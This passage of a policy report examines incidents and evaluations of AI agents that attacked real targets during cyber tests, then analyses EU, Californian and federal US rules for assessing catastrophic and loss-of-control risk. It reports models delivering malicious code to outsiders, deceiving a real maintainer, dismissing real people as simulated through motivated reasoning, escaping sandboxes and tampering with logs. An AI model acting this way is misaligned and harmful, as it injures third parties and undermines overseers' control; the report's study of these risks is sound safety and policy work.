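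Outsiders disagreed about the experiment. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American, but Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, said, "You just don't test without monitoring."

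The conditions made the attacks possible, as Willison says, but not inevitable. Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in 34 of its 43 runs, and the five other models did so in all 44 of theirs. Removing a classifier also doesn't give a model the idea of deceiving a stranger. The incident therefore weakens the objection that models misbehave in this way only when researchers write a motive into the scenario. It is weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

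### Replaying the attack with more facts

During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. AISI wanted to know whether the model would have stopped if it had known they were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to just before the agent submitted the malicious code. A long-running agent periodically replaces its history with a summary, and the researchers added clarifications to this summary that the agent might have learned earlier. The clarifications, which they increased in number up to 16, suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the agent was on the real internet. The researchers then let the model continue, using a simulator with no internet access to produce the responses to its actions.

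Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. In other runs, the researchers stopped to ask the model about the maintainer and the limits of the task. With about four clarifications, it answered more than half the time that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. The clarifications therefore improved its answers without changing its behaviour. When the researchers also added a section to the summary explicitly ordering the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

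Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

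The replays began after the agent had chosen its plan and taken several steps, so they test whether a model will abandon an attack, not whether it will start one. The AI Security Institute has used a similar design in which a model takes over sabotage that is already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. A model that continues in most replays of one incident may therefore continue much less often in another setting.

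Järviniemi and colleagues also studied the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds that were clearly invalid. In Mythos 5's case, 90% of answers cited a settings file for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the project was a planted target, although many human programmers keep such a file. Another invalid reason, found in 12% of its answers, was that a date in 2026 was a sign of simulation, although the model was released that year. Every invalid reason supported the conclusion that would let the attack go ahead.

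The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", which sounds like the kind of language Summerfield and colleagues warned against, but they have more to support it than a striking transcript. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them, and random mistakes would not all point in one direction. The researchers propose a fairly mundane cause, which is that training may have rewarded conclusions that let a model finish its task, whether or not the evidence supported them. They had too little information about Anthropic's training to test this.

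### Models that recognise a test

AISI built 100 simulated cyber challenges to see whether the behaviour extended beyond one incident. Each had an authorised target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. AISI recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
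| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had a rate of zero, but they gave different reasons for holding back. Opus 5.5's written reasoning mostly described an attack as harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone ahead. Mythos 5 also cited obstacles when it stopped, which suggests that its 60% rate would be higher in an easier setting. Models needed skill to misbehave in this test, so the results partly reflect capability, which propensity tests are supposed to exclude. The rate for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because most of its runs reached a length limit before they were finished.

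Low rates of misbehaviour are also harder to interpret when a model may know it is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the challenge was a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests improved training may have contributed to the newer models' better behaviour, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were careful because they had recognised a test. Both explanations could be true, and a lower rate in the same 100 challenges would not distinguish between them.

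A model that thinks it is being tested has a reason to behave well, but one that notices only that its surroundings are artificial may behave worse, because it thinks no real people will be harmed. In the blackmail study, misconduct was much less common when a model said the situation was a test, whereas Mythos 5 justified attacking people by claiming they were simulated. In 89% of the simulated challenges, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its 32% may therefore overstate what it would do on the real internet.

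Järviniemi and colleagues recommend against discounting misconduct because a model has called its surroundings fake. Mythos 5 wrongly made that claim in July about a real maintainer. OpenAI also found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal use, where the work was real. At that rate, a million real runs would include about 7,600 in which a model might treat the people affected as imaginary.

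## The European Union's code of practice: scenarios as a legal duty

OpenAI could take most autonomous misbehaviour off its tracked list in 2025 because it wrote the list itself. The European Union gives developers less freedom. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies that offer the most capable models in the EU to assess severe risks, and the accompanying code of practice names loss of control as one of them. A company that signs the code must imagine how each risk could come about, test for it and estimate how likely it is.

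### What the Act requires

The duty covers "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, security, basic rights or society in general. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models.

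The Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions*, defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but sets no minimum for either. "Reasonably foreseeable" refers mainly to what a careful developer could have anticipated, not to how probable the harm is. Engineers can foresee a 1-in-10,000 accident, for example, if they understand how it would happen. The definition therefore excludes dangers that nobody can yet describe, but it doesn't exclude dangers just because they are unlikely.

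The Act's introductory passages, called recitals, help to interpret it. *Recital 110* covers some remote possibilities, mentioning models that copy themselves, problems of control, and an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city".

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate the risks, but it doesn't explain how to imagine or estimate a risk. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for doing this. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must satisfy Article 55 in some other way. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, although following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Writing scenarios is therefore a legal duty only indirectly,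 since the Act requires the assessment and the code makes scenarios part of a recognised way of doing it.

### Which risks go on the list

Signatories identify risks by two routes. In the first, a developer compiles its own list from the five areas of harm in the Act's definition. The code's examples are broad, including major accidents, damage to mental health, concentration of power and harm to animals. The developer then decides which items are systemic, using the Act's three essential conditions: a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact and be able to spread at scale. It also considers six features that make a risk more likely to qualify, such as speed, chain reactions and difficulty of reversal. OpenAI's criteria require a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, but under the code this is only one consideration.

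The second route involves no such judgement. Every signatory must assess four "specified systemic risks":

- enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model";
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

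Under the code, a developer can't remove any of these four risks from the list just because the available tests are poor, and has to find a way to measure them. This is the largest difference from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires a risk to be measurable before OpenAI tracks it.

For other risks, the developer has more discretion. It could conclude that a danger isn't significant enough or isn't specific to advanced models, and assess it no further. The code discourages doing this too readily by invoking the precautionary principle for risks where scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment". Developers are also meant to extrapolate from current trends when they identify risks. They must describe their identification process to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, so a regulator can at least see an omission.

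### From scenarios to a decision

The developer then writes "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each identified risk. The code defines a systemic risk scenario as one in which the risk might materialise. It sets no number of scenarios and no probability below which a developer may ignore one. "Appropriate", which the code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk, applies to both the number of scenarios and their detail. So a developer doesn't have to study every disaster that anyone can invent, but it has to be able to defend its selection.

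Signatories then gather information that doesn't depend on the model, from sources such as scientific literature, incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews. They can use it to correct a scenario before anyone builds a test from it. For example, records of real intrusions may show that attackers rarely need the skill a developer was planning to measure.

The evaluations come next and must be "at least state-of-the-art". They cover a model's capabilities, propensities and "affordances" (the tools, computing power and other opportunities its setting gives it). The code accepts most of the methods described so far, from question sets to trials with people. It also requires some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which is useful because tests built only from written scenarios tend to miss what their authors didn't imagine.

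An appendix sets standards for this work. Evaluators must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as the attackers in the relevant scenario could, and must minimise the chance that it underperforms on purpose. They must also be able to justify using the results to predict behaviour outside the test, for instance by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time for most risks and methods, which is longer than the Frontier Model Forum's usual estimate for a bottleneck assessment. Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model too. A developer that searches early and finds no qualified evaluators may proceed, but must count their absence as an additional source of uncertainty.

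The developer next models the risk by starting from its scenarios and setting out the paths from the model to the harm. It must then "estimate the probability and severity of harm". This is a loose form of the calculation from the start of the report. An estimate may be a range of percentages multiplied by a range of damage in euros, a cell in a matrix such as "unlikely" and "high", or a single word such as "moderate". A developer with no good data can therefore meet the duty without inventing a precise figure. But "unlikely" could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, so it is little help in comparing risks.

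Finally, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, using levels it has defined itself, called systemic risk tiers. These must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and they "may additionally" draw on estimates of risk. The developer has to take its probability estimate into account, but doesn't have to set a maximum acceptable probability. It can therefore still base the decision mostly on capability, as it would under its own framework.

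At least one tier must lie above the level the model has reached, so the developer has to describe the next stage of danger before the model reaches it. The developer must also outline which safeguards each tier would need. It must use tiers for the four specified risks, but for a risk it identified itself, it may use another kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable. It has to add a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that might fail. If it does not judge the risks acceptable, it must make them acceptable before it continues to develop, sell or use the model.

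Several provisions limit how much of the full process developers must repeat for every small update. The depth of the work should be proportionate to the risk, and developers needn't redo an assessment that still applies. They can also skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one they have already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. It must also raise no materially different scenario and have no known difference that would materially increase the risk. This resembles the relative assessments that companies already make, except that a new scenario can disqualify a model even if its scores have not risen.

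### Loss of control from start to finish

To see how much the code leaves for a developer to decide, suppose a company is about to release a model that works as an agent for days at a time. Loss of control is already on the company's list of risks. The code suggests possible sources of this risk, including the ability to evade oversight, a tendency to ignore the law and "colluding" with other models.

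The company then writes scenarios. In one, several agents working on a difficult task escape their isolated computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and spread through other organisations' systems faster than staff can shut them down. The company has to consider serious incidents and near misses involving similar models, so a developer that has never had an escape would still have to consider OpenAI's.

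The code doesn't prescribe a test for this scenario, but the company would need to know whether its model can get out of a sandbox and whether it tries to without being told to. It would need both a containment test and something like the staged temptations in the previous section. The model must be tested with tools and software equivalent to those it will have in use, so a set of questions in a chat window would not be enough for an agent that customers will connect to the internet.

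The results then go into a model of the whole path. The company might ask how often agents meet an obstacle that gives them a reason to leave, how often they try, how often the barriers fail, how long staff take to notice and how much damage follows. Tests help estimate how often agents try to leave and how often the barriers fail. The other estimates depend on records of use, exercises with staff and opinion, and the estimate of damage may be little more than a guess. The company still has to estimate the overall probability and severity, define measurable tiers and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

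A company could deliberately choose a mild scenario, label it "unlikely" and set the next tier too high. To make the work open to inspection, the code requires the company to give the AI Office a report containing its estimates, all the relevant test results and at least five random samples from each evaluation. The company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

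### How OpenAI applies the code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the public summary of the framework that the code requires and also the company's framework under a Californian law. It defines systemic risk as "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", including a contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. Both figures are far below the threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers much smaller disasters.

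It also covers more kinds of disaster. OpenAI lists all four of the code's specified risks, although its own framework dropped persuasion in 2025 and tracks only the self-improvement part of loss of control. This is good evidence that the code's fixed list has had an effect, since OpenAI did not conclude that manipulation had become easier to measure. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and still thinks that monitoring after release is often better than testing before it.

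The effect is smaller in the details. OpenAI describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical and biological weapons, and for loss of control. It describes none for harmful manipulation, although it refers there to "this risk tier", and it reports estimating probability and severity only for the other three categories. The code requires measurable tiers, evaluations and an estimate for every specified risk, so the public document appears to fall short. The fuller version that signatories must give to the AI Office may contain more. There is a similar gap for nuclear and radiological threats, which OpenAI puts in the same category as chemical and biological weapons, because the higher tiers in that category focus on biological and chemical weapons.

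OpenAI's tiers for loss of control combine skill at long projects with skill at deception. At the second tier, a model matches a human expert on sustained work and can reliably avoid detection, including by software that reads its reasoning. At the third, it outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can no longer reliably establish whether it is evading control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory too, except where they concern self-improvement.

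The July incident exposes a weakness in this scale. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not hide their reasoning, so a model can escape control without the ability to conceal that the second tier describes. The third tier is also hard to test, because an evaluator would have to show that a model can evade the evaluator's own detection methods.

OpenAI says it applies its process to models it has released and, "in some cases internally", to risks from getting around oversight. Under the code, assessment should cover the "entire model lifecycle", including development before release. This difference became much more important two months after OpenAI published the document.

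### Objections to the code

Companies objected that the code demanded too much. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Earlier that month, a group of large European companies, including Airbus, had asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. The Commission refused and said that companies that did not sign the code would still have to show that they met the Act's requirements.

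Meta had a point about the text, because Article 55 doesn't mention scenarios, risk tiers or 20 business days. But a guide to a general duty has to be more specific than the duty, and a company that dislikes this method can propose another. The complaint about uncertainty is harder to answer, because the code leaves many of its most difficult questions, including how many scenarios to write, to the company's judgment of what is "appropriate". The company may not learn whether the AI Office agrees until after it has released the model.

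Others complained that the drafters were narrowing the law. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), sent that March to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, argued that once a model counts as posing systemic risk, its provider must assess any systemic risks it may pose. On this view, the Act already treats those risks as significant, so a draft that screened them again by severity or significance would let companies ignore some of them. The final code kept significant impact as an essential condition for risks outside the four. That makes assessment more manageable, but it may also mean that the wide list of examples, from privacy to democratic processes, leads to little testing.

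By September 2026 some industry leaders were asking for more restraint, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. When asked about the proposal, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

### Enforcement since August 2026

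The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now demand access to a model to evaluate it, restrict its sale and fine its provider up to 3% of global revenue, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also fine a provider just for refusing to answer a request for information.

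The Commission began with such requests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that it had sent them to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia by 26 August. The requests covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release.

News emerged in October that the Commission was examining the summer's break-ins by agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. One topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

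Formal investigations may follow in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

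The code also requires a developer to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on an incident in May, in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The duty to report already applied by then, but the Commission did not yet have the power to enforce it.

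### Does the Act cover tests?

Any case against the two companies may depend on whether the Act applies to a model that is being tested. Article 2(8), in the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model is on the market or in service. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

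The Commission takes a broader view and told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Article 55 gives this some support, because it covers risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also explains that an exception for purely internal uses of a model doesn't extend to models with systemic risk. But that exception concerns companies using models in their own work, which is not quite the same as testing them.

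The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI intended its test to stay inside a laboratory, so an accidental escape fits that definition poorly, even if the agent attacks a real company.

One way to reconcile these provisions is to read them as covering a model's whole development once it reaches the market. A developer would then have to assess the risks of testing any model it sells, while models that never reach the market would remain exempt. The July incident involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so under this reading the duty could cover one model's part in the incident but not the other's.

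If tests are exempt, the code may not apply to the tests in which agents have escaped, even though it requires developers to consider loss-of-control scenarios of that kind. If they are not exempt, a developer could be fined for a test meant to find dangers, and might respond by running less demanding tests that find less. The Commission could reduce this problem by penalising poor containment rather than the decision to test. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators should clarify which precautions they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a developer has fixed a safety problem. He considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools, but it would do little about a model that a company never meant to sell.

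## United States: foreseeable, material and demonstrable risks

American rules limit what developers must assess mainly through the definition of risk. A developer that signs the European code must work through scenarios for each listed risk, while an American developer can first ask whether a scenario counts as a risk. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, and Congress has a bill but has not passed it. Federal agencies also test models with the developers' consent. Officials narrowed that work to "demonstrable" risks in 2025, and as far as outsiders can tell, their newest programme covers only hacking.

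### California's definition, phrase by phrase

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it sets and applies thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it chooses the thresholds and the tests itself. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

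All these duties depend on the meaning of "catastrophic risk". In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

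- provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law does not define "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal use, "foreseeable" means much the same as in the European Act, and "material" means roughly that the risk is big enough to matter to a decision. In Basic v. Levinson, a 1988 case about what companies must tell investors, the U.S. Supreme Court judged whether uncertain events were material by weighing their probability together with their magnitude. If Californian courts borrowed this approach, a very improbable harm could be material because it would be enormous. If they required some minimum probability instead,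 the same harm would not be material.

The numerical thresholds are easier to apply. They give no extra weight to a larger disaster, and neither does OpenAI's much higher threshold for severe harm. "Single incident" excludes harms that add up over many small events, however large the total. "Materially contribute" means the model does not have to be the only cause, which matters for weapons because people would do most of the work.

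The list of causes probably excludes more than the numerical thresholds do. It leaves out help with a cyberattack that people direct, since the first item doesn't mention cyber weapons and the second covers only unsupervised conduct. It also leaves out ordinary accidents. If a model running a chemical plant could misread a sensor and cause a leak that kills 100 people, that danger would not be a catastrophic risk under the law, because the model would not have helped anyone make a weapon or evaded control, and an honest mistake is not murder.

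SB 53 also has explicit exclusions, and the one for public information matters most for testing. A developer need not count the risk from information that is publicly accessible in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, so a company cannot excuse its own model by pointing to a rival's. To rely on the exclusion, an evaluator has to compare the model with the open internet, as researchers did with the control groups in the biology trials. A high score on textbook questions is weak evidence of a catastrophic risk, because textbooks are publicly accessible. But the exclusion covers only information, so it would be hard to apply to a model that diagnoses someone's failed experiment from a photograph.

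### Three scenarios

In one hypothetical case, a small group with little training tries to grow a dangerous virus. A model examines pictures of their cultures, finds the mistakes and redesigns the procedure until it works. The group releases the virus and 200 people die. This case clearly meets the definition. Developers have tested for such help for years, so they can hardly call it unforeseeable, and the assistance is expert-level and specific to the group's own work. The deaths may occur over months, but they follow from one release. Before the event, a developer could still argue that the risk wasn't material, perhaps by citing the laboratory trial in which models made no significant difference, but that argument gets weaker as models improve.

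A criminal gang that used a model to find weak companies and write ransom demands would fall outside the definition even if, over a year, it extorted $500,000 from each of 3,000 victims. The total loss of $1.5 billion would exceed the financial threshold, but it would come from 3,000 incidents, all directed by people. The law would treat the gang's attacks differently from a single attack by an unsupervised agent that cost $1.1 billion, although the gang would do more damage and recent evidence suggests that its kind of attack is more likely.

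The doubtful case is a hypothetical one that starts like OpenAI's July 2026 incident. Agents escape from a cyber test and, while looking for answers, disable a company that runs record systems for many hospitals. More than 50 patients die because doctors can't see their records. The agents would have evaded control and carried out a cyberattack without supervision, and SB 53 covers harm from development as well as from release. Before July, a developer might have said that nobody could have foreseen such an escape during a test, but that would be much harder to say now. Whether the risk is material is less clear, because the real agents took only a limited amount of data and many more things would have to go wrong before anyone died, so two careful developers could apply the same definition and reach different answers.

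The July incident may not have been reportable under SB 53. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such deception. That clause might apply, because OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs and ExploitGym was a test of hacking, not deception, but the state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".

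### New York and Illinois

Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes New York's original RAISE Act proposal as having a narrower liability standard, under which harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That standard could have excluded most of the disasters in the earlier sections. For example, a biological attack with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is foreseeable but not probable.

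Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The agreed version gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The sponsors of the federal bill group Illinois's SB 315 with these two laws as a closely related frontier safety statute. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties of this kind on developers, though laws on how people use AI would survive.

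### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it had five original cosponsors, including Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. The definition of catastrophic risk in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) follows California's closely but adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons. This closes one of the gaps, because expert help with a cyberattack that people direct could count. The definition also replaces "expert-level" assistance with assistance that "is not publicly available", and excludes losses in share value from the $1 billion threshold.

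The reporting rule is broader than California's. A developer would have 72 hours to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one was hurt. The July escape would almost certainly have qualified.

The bill's larger change is a standard for how much risk is acceptable, which SB 53 leaves developers to decide. Safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the "probability and magnitude" of both. This is the expected-loss calculation from the beginning of the report, but it applies only to risks that already meet the definition.

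Suppose a model has expected benefits worth $30 billion a year and poses the risk from the earlier calculation, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a million deaths. If a regulator values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is 100 lives, or $1 billion, a year, and the model passes easily. It would still pass if the chance were 1 in 400, with an expected loss of $25 billion, but would fail at 1 in 300, with a loss of about $33 billion. No current test could distinguish those two probabilities. The bill doesn't specify the value of a life or a method for estimating the probability, so two assessors could reach opposite verdicts from the same test results.

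A standard of this kind keeps a remote danger from blocking a very useful model. Unlike OpenAI's criteria, it also makes assessors consider how likely the danger is. But it sets no upper limit on risk. If the benefits doubled to $60 billion, the model could pass with almost twice the chance of killing a million people. Benefits can also be speculative. A developer could claim a small chance of curing many diseases, and an assessor would find that figure as hard to check as the chance of a pandemic.

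The standard also compares a model's total benefits with its total risk, whereas an economist would usually decide whether to add a safeguard by comparing its cost with the harm it prevents. In the example, a $10 million safeguard that halved the 1 in 10,000 risk would save an expected 50 lives a year. That would be well worth the money, yet the developer could refuse it because the model's benefits already exceed its risk.

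#### Licensed verifiers

The bill would require outside auditors to verify each year that a large developer follows its own framework. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also need an independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether their framework and safeguards are good enough. The IVO would have to report at least every six months and consider internal use as well as public release.

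An IVO would need a licence from a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its application would have to set out its benchmarks, metrics and methods, and how it would keep them up to date. The official could grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate "to ensure" that the models the IVO assesses meet the benefit-risk standard. The official would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the IVO's methods obsolete. This could happen often, since some biology question sets lost most of their value within months.

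This would move part of the choice between scenarios and capabilities from the developer to the government. An official who approved only benchmark-based plans would favour measurable dangers, while one who required threat modelling would widen the assessment to include improbable scenarios. The bill lets the official consult expert panels on particular risks, but it doesn't settle which kind of evidence should count for more.

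Requiring methods that "ensure" acceptable risk is difficult in practice because no validated method exists for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. A strict official might refuse every applicant. Developers would then have no assessment duty, because the duty begins up to a year after the official licenses the first IVO with room for a client. The official would probably have to accept merely reasonable methods.

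IVOs would also face conflicting incentives. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. This rewards an IVO for listing every weakness it can think of, including remote ones. But the bill would also protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, and developers would choose which licensed IVO to hire. Although the bill requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry, a lenient IVO could still be more attractive to developers.

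#### Emergency orders

If an IVO found that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. Trahan's office explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order with a new finding. The developer could request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

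The bill defines an "imminent" risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a possibility of harm. Read literally, the definition might cover any model that currently poses such a risk, even if the harm is unlikely and years away. A court might well give "imminent" its ordinary meaning instead, which is that a disaster is about to happen. For a final order, the Secretary would need a written factual basis and, if the department had published relevant methods, a technical assessment that used them. A remote scenario with no supporting test results would probably be hard to defend at the hearing.

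#### Status of the bill

Soon after Obernolte proposed the FRONTIER Act, the Hugging Face incident prompted an effort to expand it. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported on 24 August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, wanted to add rules on containing models and was pushing for a committee to take up the bill in September. On 17 September, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act does not appear to have become law by early December. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

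### The instruction to study "demonstrable risks"

Federal testing developed separately from these laws. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (it has since changed its name again). He directed the center to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

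"Demonstrable" probably means that someone can demonstrate a relevant ability in a test. It can't mean that the catastrophe has already happened, because no AI-assisted biological or chemical attack had killed large numbers of people. The test-based reading is close to OpenAI's measurability criterion and stricter than California's "foreseeable", because a careful person can foresee a danger that nobody yet knows how to demonstrate. In June 2025, many people saw loss of control as such a danger, and Lutnick did not include it among his examples.

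The instruction makes sense for a very small organisation. Its few specialists usually do better to spend two weeks getting a clear answer about hacking than a year on a speculative scenario that teaches them little. Officials can also do more with a result that shows a specific ability in a specific model. But researchers often make a danger demonstrable by working on it while it is still speculative, so a center that waits for such evidence depends on others to produce it. PropensityBench and the blackmail tests, for example, came from researchers who tried to measure behaviour that others considered hypothetical.

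The center also has limited authority. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the center access to major new models before and after release, but did not cover every frontier developer or require public results. In June 2026, the House science committee advanced another bill by Obernolte, which would establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

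### A classified test of hacking ability

President Trump narrowed the focus further on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department, which houses the center, had only a consulting role.

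Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can give agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. They can also help choose those partners. The purpose is partly defensive, because a bank or power company with early access can use the model to find and repair its own weaknesses. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence for new models.

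The order screens models for a single capability, hacking. A model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would not be covered, even though California's law would require its developer to consider the biological risk. The order also doesn't address how often a model attacks without permission, which a hacking benchmark cannot measure.

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a voluntary test of hacking capabilities, completed weeks after agents had broken into companies. But officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials had shown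 it to a select group of technology companies and generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions.

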